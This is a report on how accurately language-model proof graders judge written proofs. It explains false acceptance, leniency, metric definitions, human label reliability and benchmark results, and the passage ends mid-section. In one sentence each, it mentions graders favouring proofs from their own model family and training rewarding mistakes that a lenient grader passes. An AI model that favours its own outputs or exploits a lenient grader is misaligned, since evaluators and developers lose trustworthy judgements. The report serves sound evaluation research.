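# Leniency, missed logical gaps and self-preference in language-model proof graders

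## How a model grades a written proof and how its mistakes are counted

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement, step by step, from definitions and known results. Mathematicians write nearly all proofs in ordinary prose mixed with formulas, and they accept a proof when competent readers have checked it and found no gap. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write proofs far faster than people can read them, and researchers increasingly use language models to check proofs too. A *grader* is a language model that judges whether a written proof is correct or how many points it earns. The *author model* is the model that wrote the proof.

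Language-model graders sometimes pass proofs that contain mistakes, accept unjustified steps, overlook missing cases and circular arguments, and give credit for resemblance to a known solution. They may also favour proofs by their own model family. Most measurements of these errors concern models from 2025 and the first half of 2026, and the figures depend a good deal on how each study set up the task and whose judgement it treated as correct.

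### Why a written proof needs a reader

Suppose two students are asked to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even. One writes the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, with a and b whole numbers, and adds them to get 2(a + b + 1), which is even. The other checks that 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16 and says this proves the claim. Both reach the same true conclusion, so a grader can't tell the proof from the failed attempt by comparing conclusions.

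Many competition problems state the result to be proved, so a grader has no final answer to compare and can only judge the argument. One example is the first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses as test material. The problem asks for a proof that all the digits of n^k written in base 2n exceed a given number d once the odd number n is large enough.

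When a problem has a final answer, getting it right is weak evidence of a valid proof. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) asked human experts to read the reasoning behind correct answers to contest problems. Three models with similar final-answer accuracy differed widely in how often their proofs were correct. OpenAI's o3 gave a correct proof in only 59.5% of its answers, a drop of almost 30% from its final-answer accuracy, while the drop for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 8%.

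Lean, a widely used proof assistant, mechanically checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Its guarantee covers only the formal text, so a prose proof must first be translated, and translation can fail even when the mathematics is sound. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean. Experts judged 56 of the 137 student proofs fully correct, but the system marked 11 of those 56 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete. *LeanPRM* (2026) ran into a similar problem when using Lean to label the steps of prose proofs for a training set. In a blind audit of 30 steps that this method had classed as mathematical errors, the auditor found that 13 were sound. Most of these had been misclassified because the Lean version failed for formal reasons. The auditor was a language model, Claude Opus 5, so the figure lacks a human check.

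Models could write their proofs in Lean from the start, but in 2025 they were much worse at this than at writing proofs in prose. On a set of problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, Dekoninck and colleagues found that the best formal prover they tested solved under 19%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost 83% in prose. They add that a private system, Seed-Prover, had reached 50% with more elaborate methods. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, judge that automatic translation into a formal language still cannot handle the breadth and ambiguity of the proofs that models and people write in prose.

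### The grading task, step by step

The grader receives the problem and the proof as text. Some studies add a *reference solution* (a known correct proof) and a *marking scheme* (a list of what earns points). Ospanov and colleagues call the version with both aids "Full" and the version with neither "Blind". Their marking scheme for the digit problem awards one point for an initial closed-form expression for each digit. In the Blind version, the grader has to work out what a complete argument would contain.

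The grader also receives instructions that set the standard. Dekoninck and colleagues tell it to count a proof as correct if the proof would earn at least 5 of 7 points in ordinary contest marking. The grader may forgive a computational slip that is easy to fix, a missed edge case with an easy proof, or a skipped step that takes little reasoning. It should fail a proof that calls a non-obvious step trivial, omits heavy algebra, generalises from a pattern without proving anything about it, or cites a theorem too obscure to find with a quick online search.

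The grader then writes an analysis of the argument and ends with a verdict, which is either pass/fail or a number of points. Points usually run from 0 to 7, as at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for school students. One prompt, printed in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), requires a whole-number score, a detailed assessment with a rationale, and a list of specific errors, which is left empty for a score of 7. Grayzel's *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) limits graders to four scores: 0 (incorrect), 1 (partial), 6 (almost correct) and 7 (correct). This scale suits a pass/fail decision but excludes the middle grades that human markers often give.

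The same grader can return different verdicts on the same proof, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. Naik and colleagues ran a grader on each proof three times and report *self-consistency*, the share of proofs on which all three verdicts match. A study may also combine several verdicts on a proof, either by taking the majority or by passing the proof only if every verdict is favourable.

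### Who uses the verdicts

Benchmarks, which rank models on a fixed set of problems, are the most visible users of model graders. Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, test a model on 300 textbook exercises with 16 solutions to each. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna reviews every solution eight times and accepts it only if no review finds a substantive error. Each model tested therefore needs 38,400 reviews, more than any panel of mathematicians would take on. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the IMO-Bench paper, compared its own grader, ProofAutoGrader, with human experts on 840 solutions by 14 models and found a high correlation. The grader still missed some high-level logical errors and marked down some unconventional but correct solutions, and the paper recommends it as an addition to human verification.

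Graders also choose among several attempts at one problem. Dekoninck and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write eight proofs per problem and then pick one. Picking by verdict or by score raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to 36%, and a tournament of pairwise comparisons raised it to 47%. Selection helps on average, but it gives a lenient grader more chances to pass a flawed proof. If all eight attempts are flawed and the grader independently passes each with probability 1/4, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%.

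The third use of a grader is in training. A developer can reward a model for proofs that the grader passes, or build a loop in which a model writes, criticises and revises. Grayzel points out that such a loop needs a judgement at every step. If the grader regularly passes one kind of mistake, training would reward the model for making it.

### The human grade as yardstick

A grader's error rate measures how often it disagrees with people, so the human labels deserve as much scrutiny as the models. For the Open Proof Corpus, 13 judges labelled 5,062 proofs of 1,010 contest problems over four weeks. The judges were former IMO participants or had reached the final stages of their country's selection. Six models wrote the proofs: o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Mini, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek R1. About 84% of the problems were of high-school level and the rest undergraduate, and the judges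 found 43% of the proofs correct. They could consult the official solution where one existed, and they gave a short justification with each label. They could also abstain or mark a verdict as uncertain, and did so for fewer than 3% of the proofs.

After several hundred proofs, the human judges began to see a summary by o4-mini that listed possible problems without giving a verdict. As a sensible but indirect check for bias, Dekoninck and colleagues compared how often o4-mini, acting as a grader, agreed with the judges before and after the change. They found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries had introduced no bias.

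About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed in 90.4% of cases, with a margin of 2.6 points either way. To turn that into an error rate, suppose that every judge errs with the same probability p and that one judge's errors are independent of the other's. Two judges agree when both are right, with probability (1 − p)², or when both are wrong, with probability p². So

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p².

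Expanding the right-hand side gives 2p(1 − p) = 0.096, so p ≈ 0.05 and each judge mislabels about one proof in twenty. Given the margin of error on the agreement rate, each judge's error rate could be roughly 3.6% to 6.5%.

The independence assumption matters more than that margin. When two judges disagree on a pass/fail question, exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreements alone account for an error rate of 4.8% per judge. The remaining errors occur on proofs that both judges get wrong, which can't be identified from agreement figures. If the judges err independently, these make up p² of the proofs, about a quarter of a percent. If instead a subtle flaw fools both judges in 3% of proofs, they still agree 90.4% of the time, but each is wrong 7.8% of the time. That seems quite possible, since a flaw that one expert overlooks is probably hard for another to see.

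Human graders also tend to err in one direction, by missing mistakes. Most of the inconsistencies in the Open Proof Corpus came from errors that a judge had overlooked. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports the same pattern among teaching assistants, who often disagreed because one of them had missed a mistake. Some proofs labeled "correct" are therefore flawed, and a grader that spots the flaw looks too harsh. For example, suppose that judges label 360 of 1,000 proofs "correct" and mislabel 5% of all the proofs, always by missing a flaw. Then 50 of the 360 are flawed, and a perfect grader would fail all 50 and appear to reject about 14% of the correct proofs.

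Graders disagree more on finer scales. Two experts gave exactly the same 0–7 grade to 58% of the 48 proofs in Ospanov and colleagues' set, and came within one point on 85%. On research-level problems, human graders in *IMProofBench* (2025) agreed exactly in 56.2% of comparisons on a scale of only 0 to 3, and within one point in 89.6%. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the proof contained incorrect logic. Experts find it easier to agree that a proof fails than on what is wrong with it, so counts of graders' mistakes by type are less reliable than counts of wrong verdicts.

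Some studies correct their labels through discussion or by asking another expert. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), five experts graded more than 40% of the solutions twice and flagged differences of more than one point for resolution. For *QEDBENCH*, a benchmark of 272 university-level problems, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) assigned two experts to each problem where they could and called in a third to settle disputes.

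### The measures and their conflicting names

A *flawed proof* is one that human experts marked as incorrect or incomplete under the study's own standard. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of flawed proofs that the grader passes, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of correct proofs that it fails. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of correct proofs that the grader passes and the share of flawed proofs that it fails.

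Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the human label, is misleading when most of the proofs have the same label. In a sample of 200 proofs that Grayzel drew from an IMO-style benchmark, a grader that failed every proof would match the human label 71.5% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as for coin-tossing. Grayzel therefore also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and is zero for any grader that always gives the same verdict.

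For graders that award points, the simplest measure is the *mean score difference*, the grader's score minus the human score, averaged over all proofs. A positive value indicates *leniency*, a systematic tendency to score proofs higher than people do, and a negative value indicates harshness. Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in this average. If people give half the proofs 0 and the other half 7, a grader that awards 3.5 to everything has a mean difference of zero, even though its scores don't distinguish good proofs from bad ones.

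Papers do not share a common set of names for the two kinds of wrong verdict. Gonzalez and colleagues use "false positive" for passing a flawed proof, while Naik and colleagues use it for failing a correct one. The first usage treats "this proof is correct" as the positive finding, and the second treats detecting an error as positive, much as a medical test is positive when it finds the disease. Both are defensible, but a reader who assumes that "false positive rate" means the same thing in both papers will get the result backwards. From here on, this report replaces each study's own terms with *false acceptance* for passing a flawed proof and *false rejection* for failing a correct one.

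The studies also differ on where correctness begins:

| Study | Human grade that counts as correct | Name for passing a flawed proof | Name for failing a correct proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | would earn 5 of 7 or more | none (accuracy only) | none (accuracy only) |
| Grayzel | 6 of 7 or more | false positive | none (recall instead) |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | 0.9 of 1 or more | false positive, Leniency Rate | false negative, Harshness Rate |
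| Naik and colleagues | 7 of 7 | false negative | false positive |

Grayzel counts a proof that earns 6 points for a sound argument with one small omission as correct, whereas Naik and colleagues count it as flawed. A grader that passes it therefore commits a false acceptance only in the second study's main results, since an appendix to that study also reports results for a pass mark of 6. Naik and colleagues also use existing pass/fail labels for one of their three datasets, so the standard can vary even within a study.

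### How the share of correct proofs changes the picture

In a made-up example, a grader passes 95% of correct proofs and 25% of flawed ones. The 25% is optimistic for current models. Gonzalez and colleagues measured a false acceptance rate of 38.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest grader in their study. The example grader first receives 1,000 proofs, of which 360 are correct, the same proportion as in the test set that Dekoninck and colleagues used for their graders. It then receives 1,000 harder proofs, of which only 100 are correct.

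| | 360 correct, 640 flawed | 100 correct, 900 flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs passed | 342 | 95 |
| Flawed proofs passed | 160 | 225 |
| Flawed proofs failed | 480 | 675 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 77% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Flawed share of all passed proofs | 32% | 70% |
| Accuracy of a grader that fails everything | 64% | 90% |

The grader has the same error rates in both columns, so its balanced accuracy is the same. Its accuracy is only five points lower on the second, harder set, but fewer than one in three of the proofs it passes there are correct, compared with about two in three in the first set. A grader that failed every proof would have higher accuracy on the harder set, but it would never identify a correct proof.

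Differences of this size between problem sets are common. In the main part of the Open Proof Corpus, the best author model's proofs were correct 92.0% of the time on Irish Olympiad problems and 18.0% of the time on problems from the IMO Shortlist, from which the IMO's questions are chosen. A false acceptance rate that is tolerable on the first kind of problem can mean that most of the proofs that pass on the second are flawed. If only 100 proofs in 1,000 were correct, the imaginary grader would have to cut its false acceptance rate from 25% to about 5% to keep the flawed share of passes at 32%.

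## Leniency: passing flawed proofs

The 25% false acceptance rate in the made-up example would have been a good result for most graders tested in 2025 and the first half of 2026. Gonzalez and colleagues, who measured the 38.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro on university-level proofs, found that their most lenient grader passed 75% of the flawed proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues nevertheless judged the best graders close to human level on contest proofs. The studies disagree partly because they use "leniency" for several different errors.

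### What leniency covers

On a pass/fail scale, with a pass worth 1 and a fail worth 0, the mean score difference that measures leniency is the grader's pass rate minus the human pass rate. It can also be written as

leniency = (1 − c) × A − c × R,

where c is the share of correct proofs, A the false acceptance rate and R the false rejection rate. With A = 20% and R = 10%, a grader passes 10 points more proofs than people do when a third of the proofs are correct, and 4 points fewer when 80% are correct. Its error rates are the same in both cases. A leniency figure therefore means little without the false acceptance rate beside it.

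Three different grading errors can raise the average score. Suppose the task is to prove that if n² is even, then n is even. The submitted proof starts from n = 2k and concludes that n² = 4k² is even. This proves the converse, so an expert gives it 0 out of 7. One grader calls the argument complete and awards 7, which is a *missed flaw*. Another points out that the proof runs in the wrong direction but still awards 6, which is a *tolerated flaw*. A third fails the proof but awards 3 points for the correct algebra, which is *excess partial credit*. Only the first two graders pass the flawed proof.

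Gonzalez and colleagues describe an abstract algebra problem that mistakenly asked for a proof of a false statement. One model's proof claimed that the polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, a ring in which every ideal can be generated by one element. This is false because no single polynomial generates the ideal of polynomials without a constant term. An expert gave that proof 0. GPT-5.2 Pro gave 0.9 out of 1 to a proof of the same false statement and called the argument mathematically sound.

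Their best example of a grader naming a fatal flaw but still giving credit is a problem from analysis. The task was to construct a function that belongs to Lᵖ, meaning that the p-th power of its absolute value has a finite integral, and to no other Lᵠ. The proposed function also belonged to Lᵠ for every q below p, so it failed half of the task. GPT-5.2 Pro identified this problem and noted that the suggested repair could not work, but awarded 0.5 because the proof established part of the claim. Experts gave 0 and 0.25 to two failed answers to the same problem.

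Two details weaken this as an example of a tolerated flaw. A score of 0.5 is well below the study's pass mark of 0.9, so the verdict was right and only the credit was generous. Gonzalez and colleagues also asked each grader for a bare number first, then showed it that number and asked for a justification, so the written criticism may have been a defense of the score. In other runs, graders could write an analysis before or after deciding, and they frequently described substantial mathematical flaws but still gave passing or overly generous scores. This is better evidence that graders tolerate flaws, though the paper gives no count.

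GPT-5.2 Pro gave partial credit even to some submissions that made no attempt at the problem. When an author model timed out, its submission sometimes consisted of the problem statement followed by an error message. Experts gave these submissions 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro gave some of them 0.25 or 0.5 for restating the problem. It also gave 0.25 to a proof about an unrelated problem, submitted for a question about minimum spanning trees, citing the argument's coherence.

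### Seven graders and 48 experts

QEDBench, the benchmark behind these cases, draws its 272 problems from upper undergraduate and early graduate textbooks and qualifying exams in ten fields. Gonzalez and colleagues reworded them so that models could not just recall a known text. Five author models answered every problem, producing more than 1,300 proofs. The models were Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and o3-deep-research.

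The 48 human experts had at least taken doctoral-level courses, and each graded problems in the fields they publish in. They spent over 1,000 hours on the work. They scored proofs on a six-value scale: 1 for a complete proof, 0.9 for one small oversight such as a forgotten explanation, 0.75 for one small isolated mistake, 0.5 for significant flaws, 0.25 for severe failure and 0 for a proof that is missing or entirely wrong. A proof needs at least 0.9 to pass, so one small mistake is enough to fail it.

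Seven models then graded the proofs: GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen 2.5 Max, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. For each problem, they received a marking scheme that GPT-5.2 Pro had drafted, Gemini 3 Pro had checked and the experts had revised. Having drafted the schemes may have helped GPT-5.2 Pro a little.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table compares three of the graders with the experts. Gonzalez and colleagues report the pass rates, the false acceptance rates and DeepSeek-V3's false rejection rate, and the other figures are calculated from these.

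| Grader | Pass rate | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Flawed share of its passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% | about 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | about 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% | about 27% |

The last column matters most to anyone who relies on a pass. Out of 1,000 proofs with the same mix, 677 would be correct and 323 flawed. GPT-5.2 Pro would pass 741 of them, including 123 (38.0%) of the flawed ones, so about one in six of its passes (16.6%) would be flawed. As in the made-up example, this share rises when fewer proofs are correct. If 36% were correct and the error rates stayed the same, 243 of its 572 passes would be flawed, or more than two in five.

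DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts' because its two kinds of error largely cancelled out. In the same 1,000 proofs, it would pass 128 flawed ones and fail 83 correct ones, a net difference of 45. GPT-5.2 Pro's pass rate was slightly further from the experts', but it made fewer errors of each kind.

All four models gave higher average scores than the experts, but leniency does not always change a verdict. The experts' average was 0.795, against 0.830 for GPT-5.2 Pro, 0.855 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.878 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.901 for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 30.9% of all proofs higher than the experts did, but falsely accepted only 12.3% of them. For the remaining 19% or so, the higher score left the proof on the same side of the pass mark.

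### Why the sign changes from field to field

The same graders were lenient in some fields and harsh in others. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, Grok 4's average was 0.15 below the experts' and DeepSeek-V3's was 0.14 below, although DeepSeek-V3 inflated scores by as much as 0.20 in other fields. In algorithms, Gemini 3 Pro's average was 0.05 below and Grok 4's was 0.07 below.

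Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept unstated routine steps in a standard contour integral (an integral along a path in the complex plane) that models require to be written out. They think models reward arguments that look rigorous in combinatorics. Both explanations are plausible, but some of the pattern would appear even if a grader behaved identically in every field. The models that wrote the proofs had a near-perfect record in complex analysis, but in combinatorics only 27.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs and 9.1% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's passed. A grader's mistakes mostly lower the average when nearly every proof deserves full marks, but have far more room to raise it when most proofs are bad.

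At DeepSeek-V3's overall error rates, the formula for leniency puts its pass rate about 10 points below the experts' on a set where 95% of proofs are correct, and about 19 points above on a set where 40% are. The complex-analysis result also probably rests on few problems. Gonzalez and colleagues could classify 214 problems by whether a solution was online, and only six of those came from that field. Testing whether graders apply a different standard in each field would require comparing false acceptance rates field by field.

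### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A grader can correctly fail a proof for the wrong reason. Suppose a proof sets out to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter among all closed curves enclosing a given area. It shows that any curve with the shortest perimeter must be a circle and concludes that the circle is the shortest, without proving that a shortest curve exists. It also mixes up a sign convention. A grader that fails the proof only for the sign convention reaches the right verdict but misses the real gap.

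The example comes from VerifierBench, a set of 888 model-written proofs that Kong, Wu and colleagues published in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (July 2026). The problems are at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. Experts with doctoral-level training read each proof in full and separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, which a minor correction can fix. In the circle proof, the missing existence argument was fatal and the sign error was recoverable.

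Kong and colleagues score graders in two ways. Their "Rough" score depends only on the verdict and is the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), of the share of correct proofs passed and the share of flawed proofs failed, so a grader that passes everything scores zero. Their "Meta-Verification" score also checks the grader's reasons against the experts' notes. A rejection earns full credit if it identifies all the relevant errors, 0.75 if it finds the first fatal error but misses lesser ones or adds minor false alarms, and 0.5 if it misses the fatal error. Rejecting the circle proof for its sign convention alone would earn 0.5. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, makes this comparison, and its assessments agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time.

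| Grader | Correct proofs passed | False acceptance rate | Score for verdicts | Score for verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh setting) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 35.0% | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 51.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

The best score for verdicts and reasons together was 65.1. Graders lose points for incomplete reasons as well as for passing flawed proofs, so this score does not mean that the best grader passed a third of them. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs and scored 55.1 on them, an average of about 0.75 per rejection, which is the mark for finding the main error but not everything else. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 37.9% of the flawed proofs and scored 35.0, or about 0.92 per rejection, so when it did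 reject a proof, its reasons usually matched the experts'.

Two graders that look equally fallible can differ widely in leniency. GPT-5.5 passed 112 flawed proofs and failed 95 correct ones. When it failed a correct proof, it had almost always treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. Its pass rate was about 2 points too high, so it was hardly lenient by the definition above. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much smaller open model, passed 251 flawed proofs and failed only 17 correct ones, so its pass rate was about 26 points too high. Steps with faulty or missing reasoning made up most of what both graders overlooked. The next section examines this weakness.

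These rates come from proofs chosen to be hard to grade. Kong and colleagues had Intern-S2-Preview-35B grade each candidate proof several times and kept only those it sometimes passed and sometimes failed. A grader would probably do better on an ordinary sample of proofs. The filter also puts Intern-S2-Preview-35B at a disadvantage, since it selects proofs that this model graded inconsistently.

### Partial credit on olympiad problems

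Early model graders often did little better than chance at telling valid olympiad solutions from invalid ones, according to *REFGRADER* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025). It cites earlier work by the same group and *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, March 2025), which evaluated models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. *REFGRADER* and *Proof or Bluff?* both came before the models of late 2025, so their figures are weak evidence about later graders.

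In October 2025, Mahdavi and colleagues reported a narrower problem. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its maximum reasoning budget, grade two sets of proofs from 0 to 7. The first contained 90 solutions to IMO Shortlist problems, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro itself and graded by human experts on a four-point scale. The second contained 385 solutions by a dozen models to the 2025 IMO and USAMO problems, with human grades from the website MathArena. Most of these had earned zero, so the researchers kept only about one in seven of the zeros to balance the set.

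Gemini 2.5 Pro could generally tell wrong solutions from right ones, even when the errors were subtle, but it regularly overgraded solutions that deserved 0 to 4 points, often by a few points. Its grades for solutions worth 5 or more were much closer to the human ones. Its average error was 2.32 points on the MathArena set and 1.76 on the Shortlist set. Giving every solution the average human grade would have produced smaller errors, of 1.87 and 1.68 points respectively.

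The grades still correlated with the human grades, at 0.67 and 0.60, but a grader can rank proofs sensibly and be badly wrong about how many points each one deserves. Mahdavi and colleagues argue that confirming a complete proof is easier than scoring an unfinished one. To score an unfinished proof, the grader has to know how far the chosen approach still has to go, and being able to solve the problem another way doesn't help. They therefore split grading into five model calls. The model groups known solutions by similarity, finds the group closest to the submitted proof, breaks that group's solution into its main steps, distributes 7 points among them and then grades the proof. This brought its grades closer to the human ones and made its partial credit more consistent.

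*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (November 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, which also tests fine-grained grading. It has 1,000 solutions that internal Google models wrote for hard olympiad problems, each with a human grade from 0 to 7. The grader sees only the problem and the solution, and chooses one of four labels: Correct (7 points), Almost (4 to 6), Partial (1 to 3) or Incorrect (0). The four groups are roughly equal in size, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate with 54.0%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with 52.5%, the version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO with 50.2%, o4-mini with 47.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 44.3%. Accuracy counts both grades that are too high and grades that are too low as errors, so these figures alone don't show that the graders were lenient.

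The same paper's ProofAutoGrader, which also runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, looks far better. Its grades have a correlation with human grades of 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones. But it receives a reference solution and grading guidelines, which the graders in IMO-GradingBench do not. The correlations also compare each proof-writing model's average grade over 30 problems, so individual mistakes largely cancel. Uniform leniency doesn't lower a correlation either, since a grader that added one point to every model's human average would still have a perfect correlation. ProofAutoGrader is therefore useful for ranking models, but its correlations are poor evidence of how accurately it grades any single proof.

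### Why the Open Proof Corpus gives a better picture

For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5 matched the human label on 89.3% of proofs in a single pass. Their human judges agreed with each other only slightly more often, so the claim of near-human grading is fair for that material. The difference in measures doesn't fully explain the gap between this result and those of other studies. Of every 1,000 test proofs, 640 were flawed and GPT-5 misjudged 107, so its false acceptance rate was at most 16.7%, even if every error passed a flawed proof. GPT-5.2 Pro, a later model, had a rate of 38.0% on QEDBench.

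The share of correct proofs can't explain the gap either, because correcting for it widens the gap. GPT-5.2 Pro's verdicts were right about 82% of the time on QEDBench, where two thirds of the proofs were correct. If it had made errors at the same rates on a set where 36% of the proofs were correct, its accuracy would have fallen to about 73%, and the gap with GPT-5's 89.3% would have been nearly 17 points instead of 7.

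Grading in points rather than pass/fail does explain the low figures on IMO-GradingBench. A grader that always separated Correct and Almost from Partial and Incorrect, but guessed within each pair, would pick the right label only half the time and make no pass/fail errors. The published results allow an estimate of how close Gemini Deep Think came to this. It chose the right label 50.2% of the time, and its average error was 18.4% of the scale, or 1.29 points. The labels convert to 7, 6, 1 and 0 points, so even a perfect grader would be off by 0.27 points on average. Choosing the wrong label within a pair adds one point. Let x be the share of proofs that the grader puts in the wrong pair and C the average cost of doing so. Then, approximately,

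0.27(1 − x) + (0.498 − x) + Cx = 1.29.

C should be between 4.5 points, if most of these mistakes confuse Almost with Partial (x ≈ 16%), and 7 points, if they all confuse Correct with Incorrect (x ≈ 9%). So a grader with 50% accuracy on four labels would have agreed with people on roughly 84% to 91% of verdicts at a pass mark of 4 points. Dekoninck and colleagues report about the same agreement. This range also fits Mahdavi and colleagues' finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro separated good solutions from bad ones well.

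Scoring by points does not explain the leniency found in QEDBench or VerifierBench. VerifierBench counts verdicts, not points. For QEDBench, Gonzalez and colleagues repeated their test with a prompt that allowed only pass or fail, and the lenient graders stayed lenient.

The mathematics is harder to rule out as an explanation. Most problems in the Open Proof Corpus are at high-school level, whereas QEDBench and VerifierBench cover university courses, where a grader needs more background knowledge to spot a misused theorem. Advanced material probably doesn't explain all of the difference, though, since the worst inflation in QEDBench occurred in combinatorics, a common topic in school olympiads. None of these studies gave the same grader school and university proofs under one prompt and one standard, so the effect of the mathematics can't be separated from the effects of other differences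 between the studies.

The prompts also differed. Dekoninck and colleagues specified which slips to forgive and which omissions to punish, and their grader wrote an analysis before its verdict. On QEDBench, the grader had to give a number with no written explanation, which may have hurt models such as Llama 4 Maverick that don't reason at length before answering. But asking for an analysis is evidently not enough on its own to prevent leniency. The graders on VerifierBench wrote a detailed analysis first, under instructions to judge poorly justified steps conservatively, and still passed between 27% and 62% of the flawed proofs in the table above.

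The way Kong and colleagues selected proofs explains some of VerifierBench's low scores, but it does not affect QEDBench, where the graders received everything the author models produced.

The remaining cause, the standard of rigour, is probably the largest. The Open Proof Corpus passes a proof at 5 out of 7, or 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, while QEDBench requires 0.9. One of Gemini 3.0 Pro's algebra proofs scored 0.75 in QEDBench, and so counted as flawed, partly because it never justified why a certain isomorphism leaves every rational number unchanged. The missing argument takes about two lines, because the map sends 1 to 1 and preserves sums and quotients, so it sends every fraction to itself. Dekoninck and colleagues told their graders to forgive a skipped step of that size. Passing the same proof could therefore be correct in one study and a false acceptance in the other. Kong and colleagues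 are stricter still, since a proof in VerifierBench counts as correct only if it has no fatal or recoverable error. Their prompt does not tell the grader that a notation slip is enough to make a proof incorrect.

It is unclear how much of the 38.0% this explains. On QEDBench the average human score was 0.795 and 67.7% of proofs scored 0.9 or 1, so the failed proofs averaged between 0.37 and 0.58, and many of them scored well below 0.75. But GPT-5.2 Pro passed fewer than two in five of the failed proofs, and most of those could still be near misses, apart from clear blunders like the false algebra statement. Gonzalez and colleagues have released their grades, so anyone could recompute the false acceptance rates with a pass mark of 0.75. VerifierBench allows a similar check by counting a proof as flawed only if the experts marked a fatal error.

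## Unjustified steps accepted as proved

On VerifierBench, even GPT-5.5 overlooked most steps with faulty or missing reasoning. Missing reasoning is especially hard to catch because the grader has to notice the gap and then decide whether the author had to fill it or could leave it to the reader. A false formula is easier to catch because it is written in the proof and a counterexample can refute it.

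### Gaps, false steps and permitted omissions

A *justification gap* is a necessary step that a proof asserts without support, whether or not the step is true. Suppose the task is to prove that 24 divides p² − 1 for every prime p greater than 3.

A complete proof factors p² − 1 into (p − 1)(p + 1). Because p is odd, the two factors are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4 and their product is a multiple of 8. One of the three consecutive numbers p − 1, p and p + 1 is a multiple of 3, and it can't be p. So 8 and 3 both divide the product, and therefore 24 does. Other authors might write some of these steps differently:

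| Step as written | What it is | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Both factors are even, hence 8 divides the product." | Justification gap | The conclusion is true, but two even factors guarantee only a multiple of 4, as 2 × 6 = 12 shows. |
| "Both factors are even, hence 16 divides the product." | False step | For p = 5 the product is 24. |
| "8 and 3 divide the product, hence 24 does." | Routine omission | The missing remark, that 8 and 3 have no common factor, is one that most readers supply at once. |
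| "By Fermat's little theorem, p² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3." | Citation of a known theorem | The theorem is standard, and its condition, that 3 does not divide p, holds. |

Adding that the two even numbers are consecutive justifies the claim about the factor 8. The claim about 16 is false, so no added reason could justify it. A grader that notices only that a step lacks a reason must still check whether a valid one exists.

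A proof can cite a theorem in place of an argument only if the theorem exists in the form stated and its conditions hold. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) lists invented theorems and lemmas that sound plausible but are incorrect among the common faults of model-written solutions. A grader that accepts one of these has accepted an unsupported step that is probably false.

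### How much a proof must spell out

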